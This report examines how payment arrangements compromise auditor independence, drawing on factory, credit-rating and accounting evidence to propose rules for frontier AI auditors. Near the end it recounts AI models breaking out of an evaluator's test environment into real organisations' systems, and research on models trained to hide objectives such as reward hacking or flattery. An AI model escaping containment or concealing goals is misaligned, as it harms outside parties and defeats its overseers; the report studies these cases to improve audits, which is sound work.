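Clothing brands and other buyers often require their suppliers to undergo audits of working conditions. Sometimes the buyer pays, and sometimes the factory or its agent does. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, all of which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009, at 5,819 factories in 66 countries.

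Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit, a drop from about 6.5 to 5.9 per audit. The statistical model compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories, such as size or industry, cannot explain the result. The model also controlled for the auditors' training and experience, and for whether the visit was unannounced.

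However, buyers nearly always decided who would pay, so payment was not randomly assigned. The researchers' interviews suggested that a factory's record did not influence the decision, but if it sometimes did, the 8% figure would partly reflect real differences in working conditions. Short and colleagues also had no back-checks, so they could not tell how many violations the auditors missed under either arrangement.

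The effect of who pays is about as large as the effects of other features of an audit that attract much less attention. Teams with both men and women recorded 7% more violations than all-male teams, and teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4% fewer. A regulator that considered only who paid the auditor would miss these differences.

A change in who paid for bond ratings in the 1970s allowed an unusually clean comparison between ratings paid for by issuers and ratings paid for by investors. Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

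Before the switch, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. Afterwards, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in borrowers' finances could not explain the change, because Moody's had rated the same bonds. Jiang and colleagues estimated the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, enough to lower a borrower's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point.

S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern fits a conflict of interest better than a general correction of earlier ratings that might have been too harsh.

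Having someone other than the audited company pay may only change the direction of the bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings can lean towards what investors want when investors pay, though scrutiny from a company's more sophisticated investors can counteract this. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but disputes that ending issuer pay would by itself make ratings more accurate. Removing the incentive to flatter issuers may still leave agencies with little incentive to be careful.

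### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known their reports were false, because they reported measurements they had never taken. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, a subtler problem they call "moral seduction". The paper offers a theory to explain the accounting scandals of the time and does not measure how often this happens in real audits.

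*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgements. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective. If participants had been knowingly misreporting, their private judgements should have been more accurate than their public statements. The two were consistent, which suggests that participants believed their biased assessments.

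An experiment of this kind can show that the bias exists, but not how strong it becomes over years of working with one client. If the bias is common among auditors, threats and bonuses will work less well than they did in Gujarat, because auditors who believe they are objective see nothing to correct. A second opinion from someone with no tie to the client should work better.

### Accountants, fees and reputation

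The main evidence against such an effect comes from financial auditing. When an auditor seriously doubts that a company can stay in business, the audit report should include a warning, called a going-concern opinion. Clients dislike these warnings, so auditors compromised by fees would issue fewer of them to the clients that pay most. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant association between the warnings and the audit fee, the fees for other services or the total. The result held under several other statistical approaches.

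DeFond and colleagues suggest that auditors had more to lose than to gain by giving in. An accounting firm that approves a company shortly before it collapses may face lawsuits and lose the trust of other clients, and these losses can outweigh one client's fees. According to *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, defenders of credit rating agencies similarly argue that ratings are worthless once investors stop believing them. The rise in S&P's ratings suggests that the fear of losing investors' trust does not fully restrain the agencies.

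Later work on accountants is mixed. Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that Australian auditors who earned more from non-audit services were less likely to issue going-concern opinions to distressed clients. These auditors may have been lenient. They may also have raised fewer false alarms, since the profession has long argued that auditors learn useful things about a client by doing other work for it.

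Studies that found no effect may also have missed one. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* notes that going-concern opinions and similar measures may be too crude to detect a loss of independence. The more important limitation for deciding who should pay auditors is that clients paid all of these accountants. The research therefore compares large fees with small ones and cannot show what the accountants would have reported if someone else had paid.

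Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to justify reform. Nelson argued for trusting the auditing profession and collecting more data before making changes. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Their case is stronger for a new field such as AI auditing, where few firms yet depend on the existing arrangements and changing them would cost little.

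### What carries over to AI auditors

Auditors probably fear losing a client more in frontier AI than in accounting. Few developers train frontier models and their audits are expensive, so a small audit firm could easily depend on one or two contracts. Even an auditor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income if one leaves, compared with 1% for an auditor with 100.

Refusing payment removes only part of the problem. METR takes no money for its risk assessments, but it needs developers to give it access, and an evaluator can fear losing access as much as losing a fee. Anthropic gave METR employee-level access five months after METR criticised its risk report, which is encouraging. But one case cannot show how developers usually treat their critics, and most evaluators are less prominent than METR.

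Reputation probably restrains AI auditors less than it restrains accountants. A company's bankruptcy is public, and investors can look up who approved its accounts. If an AI auditor wrongly approves a safeguard, the mistake may stay hidden until someone exploits the weakness, and the developer will hold most of the evidence. AI auditors are also less likely to be sued, since the Illinois act sets no penalty for careless auditors.

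On the other hand, the leading evaluators are few and well known, so a scandal would do lasting damage to their reputations. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives to do good work, even when clients hire them. They add that, judging by recent American history, these incentives are not enough without oversight.

Back-checks will also be harder. In Gujarat, a college could repeat a reading with the same kind of equipment about ten days later. An AI developer might have changed its model or filters by then, and the second team would need the same confidential access as the first. Many AI findings also depend on judgement. An auditor who writes down 140 after measuring 200 knows the figure is false, but one who says a survey was large enough to support a safety claim may sincerely believe it. Unconscious bias is therefore probably a bigger concern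 in AI audits than in pollution audits, and a disagreement between two teams will not always prove that one was biased.

Embedding evaluators in a company may increase that bias. Short and colleagues' finding about returning auditors suggests that familiarity makes inspectors slightly more lenient or narrows what they look for. But replacing evaluators every few months would waste the time they had spent learning how the company works. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors and suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit complex clients.

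AI audits are unlikely to produce enough data to measure these effects directly, so the argument will have to rely heavily on evidence from other fields. In the factory audits, the difference was a drop from 6.5 to 5.9 recorded violations. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size at the usual 5% significance level would require about 270 audits under each payment arrangement, even if the counts varied only as much as simple chance predicts. Six developers, each audited once a year, would take 90 years to produce the 540 audits needed.

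### FrontierMath and undisclosed funding

Hidden funding has already caused a dispute in AI, though over a benchmark and not an audit. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. OpenAI had helped to fund it, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that this became public only when OpenAI announced a record score on the test. By 21 January 2025, *Fortune* had covered the criticism in Meyer's (2025) *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

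Epoch AI conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not made clear its agreement with OpenAI about data access and ownership. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public as well. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* wanted to see whether OpenAI would put its commitments on data use in writing.

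None of these accounts shows that OpenAI's money changed the problems or the score. The arrangement damaged independence in appearance, because readers had taken the benchmark for an independent test and could not ask what its funder had received in return. Access mattered as much as money, because a developer that sees test problems in advance could train its model on them. Disclosing only the funding would therefore have been inadequate. An AI auditor should likewise disclose which tests the developer saw beforehand.

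Epoch AI lists its donors and the amounts they gave in *Our funding*, including a grant of only $70,000 for improving FrontierMath. However, disclosure does not make anyone less biased, and it can backfire. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) cites earlier research which found that people who disclose a conflict may feel free to act on it because they have given fair warning. Disclosing that the developer paid for an audit could therefore make the auditor less cautious, while making readers more cautious.

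## Which payment arrangements protect an auditor's independence?

An auditor is under the least pressure when the developer can't choose or drop it and when someone is likely to discover a softened report. The fee rules in Illinois and California ensure neither condition. They ban the most obvious incentives, such as a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still hope that the developer will hire it again. Other arrangements would weaken that incentive, though each has a drawback.

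### What the fee rules in Illinois and California achieve

The act that the Illinois General Assembly passed bans financial interests between auditor and developer. This removes one reason for leniency, since an auditor with shares in the developer would lose money by publishing a damaging report. The act also bans result-based pay, which rules out a bonus for finding "substantial compliance". The lead auditor must sign the report and certify its results. Brundage and colleagues cite research from financial auditing in which a similar requirement improved audits.

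The ban on financial interests may not apply to the auditor's staff. It covers "the third party", and the act separately requires the report to list conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. An analyst with shares in the developer might therefore be allowed to stay on the team if the report disclosed the shareholding. Such cases will be common, because many frontier AI experts hold shares in AI developers and can't easily sell them while the companies are private. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

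California's SB 813 also bans result-based pay. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, it lets an independent verification organisation (IVO) charge "reasonable market rates", which should rule out fees high enough to amount to a bribe. But a market rate can also be too low. In Gujarat, plants typically paid far less for a pollution audit than a proper one cost. Frontier AI audits hardly have a market rate, since developers negotiate contracts in private and METR charges nothing for risk assessments. California could test fees better by comparing them with the cost of the work in the audit plan.

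SB 813 also directs the state agency to consider whether an IVO depends on the developer for its operations or management. The law sets no limit on how much of an IVO's income may come from one developer. The agency could add a limit when it writes its criteria, because the law directs it to consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgement.

Brundage and colleagues say that banning result-based pay "is not sufficient", because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

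### A simple model of the temptation

Suppose an auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to play it down. Let *q* be the chance that a candid report loses the client and *V* the value of the future fees at stake. Let *p* be the chance that someone discovers a softened report and *L* the auditor's resulting loss, from lawsuits, penalties or departing clients. An auditor who cared only about money would soften the finding if

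*q* × *V* > *p* × *L*

The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Case | Expected loss from candour (*qV*) | Expected loss from softening (*pL*) | Which pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × $10m = $5m | 0.1 × $30m = $3m | Softening |
| Discovery becomes twice as likely | 0.5 × $10m = $5m | 0.2 × $30m = $6m | Candour |
| The developer can rarely drop the auditor | 0.1 × $10m = $1m | 0.1 × $30m = $3m | Candour |

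With the other numbers unchanged, candour becomes more profitable for the auditor once *p* rises above about 17% or *q* falls below 30%. A regulator could also raise *L* above $50 million, but a small nonprofit can't lose more money than it has. If the most an auditor could lose were $12 million, *p* would have to exceed about 42% for candour to be more profitable.

Suppose the auditor in this model would also receive a $1 million bonus for a clean report and lose $2 million on its shares after a bad one. Candour would then cost it $8 million on average instead of $5 million. The Illinois rules remove the extra $3 million, but the remaining $5 million still exceeds the $3 million the auditor can expect to lose by softening its report.

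The model leaves out several factors. Many auditors would report the fault even at a loss. Others would play it down without calculating the benefit, because they had come to believe it was minor. The developer may have picked a lenient auditor to begin with. Skipping tests saves money, which makes a poor audit more attractive than it is in the model. A reputation for leniency may also bring in work from other developers, while a reputation for rigour may attract insurers. Nobody has measured *p* or *q* for AI auditors, so the model can show whether an arrangement encourages or discourages reporting the fault, but not whether the incentive to report is strong enough.

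### Assigning auditors from a pooled fund

The most direct way to lower *q* is to have someone other than the developer choose the auditor and pay it from a central pool. This was one of the changes that together led auditors in Gujarat to report more honestly.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a similar fund for AI. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, and the fund would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each of the top companies. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately deep audit (AAL-2) starts at $1 million. At that price, even $10 million would pay for about ten audits, so a lack of money need not prevent them.

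Control of the fund matters more. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run it, with advice from industry and civil society, but they would have the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, set it up and provide the initial money. Even if assessors no longer worried about losing a single developer's business, they might worry that all the developers could stop paying into the fund. Compulsory contributions would prevent this, and so would a board that gave contributors no say over which assessors get work.

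Assigned auditors may also lack the right expertise. A lottery that sent cybersecurity specialists to judge a biological safeguard would produce an independent but useless report, so the fund would have to draw from a separate list for each risk. Some lists might contain only two or three names. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation.

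Access would probably be slower too. A developer has to give each new team accounts, equipment and security training, and has less reason to hurry for an auditor it did not choose. It may also worry that an auditor who has just left a rival will carry ideas between the two companies. Assignments of two or three years would reduce these problems and give the auditor time to learn how the company works.

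California may go this way, since the governor's expert panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to developers itself.

### What a levy can pay for

Companies can't stop paying a levy when they dislike the results, as they can with a voluntary pool. American listed companies fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through a compulsory annual fee, but they still choose and pay their own auditors. The levy therefore raises *p* by paying for inspections of audits, but leaves *q* mostly unchanged.

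A levy could also pay the AI auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues say that even a small levy could in some cases support a large expansion of AI auditing. For example, a levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $500,000 from a company just above the Illinois threshold of $500 million, which is within their estimated price range for the most basic audit, AAL-1.

According to the law firm Cooley, large developers in Illinois must pay assessments that support the administration of the act, as they must in New York. The Illinois legislature could add the cost of back-checks to these assessments. Developers would still hire their own auditors, but an auditor would know that a second team might repeat some of the work. Rechecking a random 20% of audits would by itself give a *p* of 0.2 only if the second team caught every softened result. If it caught three in four, the state would need to recheck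 about 27% for the same *p*.

A levy makes auditors and their overseers depend on the state. Legislators set the rate and can cut it after an unwelcome report, so the rate should be fixed for several years at a time.

### Payment by insurers or governments

Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. An early version of this worked in German industry. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. If its inspector missed a crack, the association paid for the damage. TÜV Rheinland had no such stake when it certified PIP's breast implants, because it didn't insure the company.

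For frontier AI, insurers may care too little about the worst outcomes. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one, and if the policy excludes AI-related harm, the insurer has no reason to commission an audit. Insurers have asked governments to decide which exclusions they may use, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to answer quickly. Koivula and Tlaie add that insurers will find AI harder to insure than cars, because one failure could cause losses worldwide. They also say strong liability laws are needed to make developers responsible for the harm.

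An insurer might also prefer unfavourable findings that justify a higher premium, just as investors who pay for credit ratings may influence those ratings in their own favour. The insurer has no obvious reason to publish what it learns. Its audit would be useful evidence for a regulator, but only if the contract allowed the regulator to see it.

The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports Miles Brundage's view that insurers could push developers towards audits even without government mandates. "Insurance moves fast," he said. But it may also lead quickly to shallow audits if several insurers compete for a developer's business and the one that asks the fewest questions wins it.

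Governments can be more patient funders. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. No developer can withdraw that money, but the institute still relies on developers' cooperation for access, and a government that buys AI companies' products or wants them to invest in its country has interests of its own. A fixed budget and a legal right to publish would give such an institute some protection from ministers, but only a legal right of access would protect it from developers.

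### Rotation and limits on other services

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year at their own expense. When the act was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) called for the law to separate auditing from consulting, so that auditors would not go easy on a platform to protect their consulting contracts.

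The final law partly does this. Article 37, in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires auditors to commit not to provide certain other services to the platform for 12 months after the audit. It also bans contingent fees and stops an auditor from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. A similar rule in Illinois would probably make Accenture choose between auditing Anthropic and running a joint business group with it. However, large firms may decline the audit when consulting pays better, which would leave fewer auditors to choose from.

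Limits on how long an auditor can serve reduce *V*, because an auditor near the end of its term has few fees left to lose. Suppose an audit earns $1 million a year and the model's other numbers stay the same. After the first of ten audits, nine remain, so candour costs the auditor $4.5 million on average and softening costs $3 million. Softening pays for the first three audits, breaks even at the fourth and loses money after that. With a five-year limit, it never pays. A ten-year limit therefore leaves much of the temptation in place.

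Auditor rotation also can't do much on its own. Gujarat already limited auditors to three years with the same plant before the experiment began, and they still routinely invented readings. Each plant chose its next auditor from the same market, where lenient auditors won business. Frequent changes also waste what an auditor has learned about a company, which is a bigger loss at a frontier AI company than at a simple factory. A possible compromise is to replace the lead auditor every few years and keep some of the specialists.

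The ten-year limit has not yet had a chance to work, since Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), who work for the accounting firm KPMG, were discussing only the second annual round of audits. A more immediate weakness is that the platform judges whether its own auditor is independent, as the developer does in Illinois. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs how auditors carry out this work and also sets out the steps by which platforms verify their auditors' capabilities and independence, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

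### Caps on income from one client

A cap limits the share of an auditor's income that may come from any one client. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields usually set the cap at 10% or 15% of annual fees. If all clients paid equally, an auditor would need at least ten to stay within a 10% cap and at least seven to stay within a 15% cap.

A specialist in frontier AI might not find that many clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may need to be higher, and point out that an auditor could meet it more easily by also serving other AI companies or doing other work. That other work must not be consulting for the developers it audits.

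A cap also favours large firms, because a $1 million audit is a trivial share of their income. But a large firm's AI audit team may still get most of its work from one developer, and the partner in charge may lose a bonus if that developer leaves. A regulator should therefore apply the cap to the team as well as the firm.

The cap helps because the auditor can survive losing the client, and people find it easier to be honest when their jobs do not depend on the outcome. It does not change *q* or *V*, since a $10 million client is worth $10 million to any auditor. In a field this small, a regulator could start with a cap of about 30%, require public disclosure above 15%, and lower both as more developers come under audit.

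### Refusing developers' money

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, including from foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. It now also turns down donations made by frontier companies' employees or at their direction. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, earlier wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to employees' donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

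METR still accepts free use of developers' models, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed this free access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR could buy some of it at the public price, but nobody sells access to unreleased internal models. So for METR, *V* is mostly access, which refusing fees does not reduce.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that Miles Brundage co-founded to promote frontier AI auditing, accepts credits for using developers' models but no cash from the developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). Brundage says in *The Launch of AVERI* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered such credits, and that no donor provides a majority of the funding. AVERI's donors include current employees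 of frontier companies below executive level, whose money METR would refuse. Another donor is the AI Underwriting Company, which owns AIUC-1 and has a commercial interest in the growth of auditing. AVERI plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor, so these ties matter less than they would at METR.

Depending on donors can limit an auditor's capacity. Barnes said that fundraising limited METR's recruiting, given how much AI companies pay. When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, The Decoder reported. Donor funding may also bias auditors in the opposite direction, because people who give money to study dangerous AI may be more impressed by alarming findings than by reassuring ones. In *Why donate?*, METR says that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations independent. That range protects METR from any one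 donor's influence, but less well from a view that most of them share.

Other evaluators believe developers should pay. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says Apollo generally asks for fair market pay. Apollo refuses contingent fees, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and takes staff with a financial interest off the evaluation. The research nonprofit FAR.AI says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services to avoid subsidising private companies.

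They have a point, because a free audit is in effect a donation to a very rich company, and charity is unlikely to fund every audit that Illinois will require from 2028. METR's approach suits a few difficult investigations, where credibility matters most and donors can see what they are paying for. For compulsory annual audits, a levy on developers looks better, with an independent body assigning the auditors, because developers would still pay but would not choose who audits them. Brundage and colleagues find little evidence on how well the alternatives work and recommend no particular model, though they wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

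### What a reference standard could test from documents

A body that recognises auditors can examine their contracts and accounts, though it can't observe their motives directly. Many of the records already exist. FAR.AI publishes its annual tax filings, Illinois will require each audit report to disclose conflicts of interest, and SB 813 makes IVOs report relevant changes in their funding every year.

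| Criterion | Evidence | Reason to fail or investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Pay does not depend on findings | Contract, amendments and invoices | A bonus, discount or refund linked to the result |
| The fee covers the planned work | Audit plan, timesheets and budget | A fee well below cost with no other funding |
| The developer cannot punish candour | Contract and access agreement | A right to dismiss the auditor or cut off access without giving a reason |
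| No client dominates | Income by client, for the firm and the audit team | A share above the cap |
| Benefits in kind count as income | Record of free credits and access, valued at public prices | Large benefits left out of the accounts |
| No conflicting services | Client list for the year before the audit, and a commitment for the year after | Consulting or a joint business with the developer |
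| Staff have no stake in the result | Signed declarations of shares, job offers and past employment | A lead auditor with shares in the developer |
| Service has a limit | History of past audits | No date for replacing the auditor or the lead |
| Donors have no control | Gift policy and list of major donors | A donor who may approve, delay or edit findings |

The standard should make some of these rules absolute, including the bans on result-based pay, on lead auditors holding shares, and on donors controlling findings. Auditors of any size can meet them at little cost. The rules on caps, service limits and free credits need more flexibility while there are few auditors, but an auditor that uses an exception should say so on the first page of its report.

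Spoken promises of future work will not appear in documents, but a regulator could catch some of them by checking the auditor's client list again a year later. If a developer that received a surprisingly mild report has since hired the auditor as a consultant, the regulator should have a second team repeat part of the audit.

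## How would an equivalence decision on an AI auditor be made, step by step?

No regulator appears to have made an equivalence decision on a frontier AI auditor yet, but one could build a procedure from existing practice in food benchmarking, accreditation and AI research.

Suppose a state agency does this and two fictional organisations, Harbour and Quill, apply. Harbour is a certification body with 400 staff and 20 years' experience of management audits. It is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 but employs nobody who can test a model. Quill is an evaluator with 14 staff, mostly machine-learning researchers and biologists, who are very good at finding dangerous capabilities. It lets staff lead audits of companies whose shares they own, as long as they tell their manager.

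### Step 1: Fix the scope and the assurance level

The agency first writes down what recognition would cover, because "AI safety auditor" can describe many kinds of work. Here, recognition would cover an annual audit of whether a frontier developer follows its safety framework, at a moderate assurance level (AAL-2). The audit includes the auditor's own tests of safeguards against biological misuse. The agency divides this scope into procedures and model testing, so an applicant can be recognised for just one. Harbour and Quill both apply for the whole scope.

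The agency also has to confirm that each applicant offers audits. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed the literature on auditing whole AI systems and found that most of the "audits" lacked an external, independent auditor. More than half the documents did not specify the auditor's role. Many of these were proposals, so the review mainly shows how loosely researchers use the word. The agency therefore asks who signs the report and which standard the audit uses.

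### Step 2: Map the scheme against the reference standard

For each clause of the reference standard, the applicant cites the page of its own manual that meets the requirement, as programme owners do for GFSI. The agency's assessors check the citations and score each criterion out of ten, with a minimum of six for essential criteria.

| Criterion | Status | Harbour | Quill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that staff follow the framework | Essential | 9: samples records, interviews staff | 6: sound but brief interviews |
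| Testing models for biological misuse | Essential | 1: reads the developer's own results | 9: designs and runs its own tests |
| Independence | Essential | 9: bars shareholders and consultancy | 3: shareholders may lead audits |
| Security of its own systems | Essential | 8: holds documents only, under strong controls | 7: isolates the models it tests |
| Reports that state evidence and limits | Essential | 8: clear and consistent | 8: detailed and candid |
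| Time with the developer | Can be offset | 5: ten days | 9: three months |
| Size of permanent staff | Can be offset | 9: 400 people | 4: 14 people |

These scores rest on written rules, so the agency treats them as provisional until it has seen each applicant's work.

### Step 3: Separate essential criteria from those that can be offset

An applicant can offset a weakness if another part of its audit would catch the same faults. Harbour spends only ten days with a developer, but it could make up for this with remote access to the records. Quill has few permanent staff but could bring in specialists under contract.

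Nothing else in Harbour's audit makes up for its inability to test models. Interviews won't reveal that a safeguard fails under a determined attack the developer never tried. Quill's technical skill doesn't make up for its weak independence rules either, and it may make the problem worse, because readers are more likely to believe a softened report from an expert.

Averaging the scores would hide both problems. Harbour averages 7.0 and Quill 6.6, so with a pass mark of six the agency would recognise both for everything. Suppose a developer has 20 serious faults, ten in its procedures and ten in its model's safeguards, and Harbour finds nine of the faults in the procedures and none in the safeguards. It has found 45% of the faults, but an insurer worried about biological weapons has learned nothing useful from the audit.

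An average also depends on how finely the agency divides its criteria. If the agency split the row on reports into three rows, each scoring eight, Harbour's average would rise to 7.2 without any change in Harbour's work. Setting a separate minimum for each essential criterion avoids this.

### Step 4: Review past reports

Next, the agency itself picks eight completed audits from each applicant, since an applicant would send its best. The assessors read the unredacted reports and the working papers, and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

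Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to verify the results. The agency can test this by giving a second auditor the evidence from a file without its conclusion, then comparing the two auditors' conclusions. If the conclusions differ widely, the file is incomplete or one of the auditors has judged badly. Agreement is less informative because both auditors could be wrong.

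Harbour's files are in good order, but in its two audits of AI developers it copied the developer's figures for how often a safeguard blocked dangerous requests, without asking how hard the testers had tried to get past it. Quill's files are technically excellent. In one audit, though, a serious finding in the draft became a "minor observation" in the final report after a call with the developer, and nobody recorded why. The change may have been correct, but Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document such responses so that readers can judge.

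Past reports also reflect how much developers let each auditor see. Developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), and researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An auditor who found two faults through an ordinary account may be more skilled than one who found five with full access to the model. If the agency counted findings or famous clients, it would in effect let developers choose which auditors it recognised. It should record the access behind each report, and let newcomers who have never had deep access show their skill in a proficiency test, where everyone gets the same access.

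### Step 5: Observe a live audit

The agency's assessors then watch each applicant at work inside a developer. An AAL-2 audit lasts months, so they attend only a few stages. These should include an interview, a round of tests, and the meeting where the developer responds to the draft findings, which is where pressure on the auditor is most likely to show. As a condition of the audit, the developer admits the assessors under the same confidentiality terms as the auditor.

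Harbour's team asks for a random sample of risk reviews instead of accepting the ones the developer offers, and finds one dated a week after the release it was meant to precede. Later, the developer presents its biological test results, and nobody on the team has any questions. Quill's team notices that the model it was given has a stricter filter than the one customers use, and insists on testing the customer version. But in the closing meeting, the lead evaluator, who owns shares in the developer, agrees to drop a chart that the developer dislikes, and nobody can tell whether the shares influenced him.

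Auditors are probably more careful when someone is watching, so a good performance under observation shows that an applicant can audit well, but not that it usually does.

#### The auditor's own security

The observers also check how an auditor contains the models it tests. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a test environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed.

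Irregular's chief executive said that the isolation controls had not been set up for the tests and that the company corrected the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic described the cause as a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, so the two companies may share the blame. The models had been told that they had no internet access.

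Clients and the public learned about the problem slowly. In August, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the problem had affected other clients. It later said that the cases at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were one issue, and that it had told the four companies in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies disclosed their cases separately, with Google last.

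All four companies had trusted Irregular to test their models, so an evaluator's standing with developers does not replace a security check. The agency should make three rules essential. First, someone other than the person who built the test environment must confirm before each run that it is isolated. Second, the auditor must record the configuration used in every run so that it can trace which clients a fault affected. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* develops this idea. Third, the auditor must tell affected clients and the agency about a failure within a fixed time, such as three days.

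Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. With a common standard, evaluators would not have to meet a different list of conditions for every developer.

Quill keeps good configuration records, but the engineer who builds each environment also checks it. The agency therefore lowers Quill's security score from seven to five.

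### Step 6: Run a proficiency test

In a proficiency test, auditors examine cases whose correct findings the organiser already knows. The agency needs one because nobody knows all the faults at the developers they have audited, so past reports cannot show how many faults the applicants missed.

To test audits of procedures, the agency can invent a company's records and plant faults in them, such as a training run missing from an official list. To test model evaluation, it needs models deliberately trained to misbehave. Both tests must also include cases with no planted flaw. Every applicant gets the same access and the same number of hours. For each case, the applicant gives a verdict, its confidence in that verdict and its evidence.

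#### What researchers have learned from planted flaws

Marks and colleagues ran an early trial of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways its trainers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Auditors can therefore sometimes uncover a concealed objective. But all the teams were looking for the same one, so the trial gives little idea of how they would do on other flaws. A team also can't retake such a test once it knows the answer.

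Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include constantly flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of two methods for training it in and two for training the model not to confess.

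The auditor in this study was an AI agent that made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any one was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. Results also depended on the behaviour being investigated. Using chat alone, the agent identified models that withheld information from people who might harm animals in 60 of 64 investigations, but models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17.

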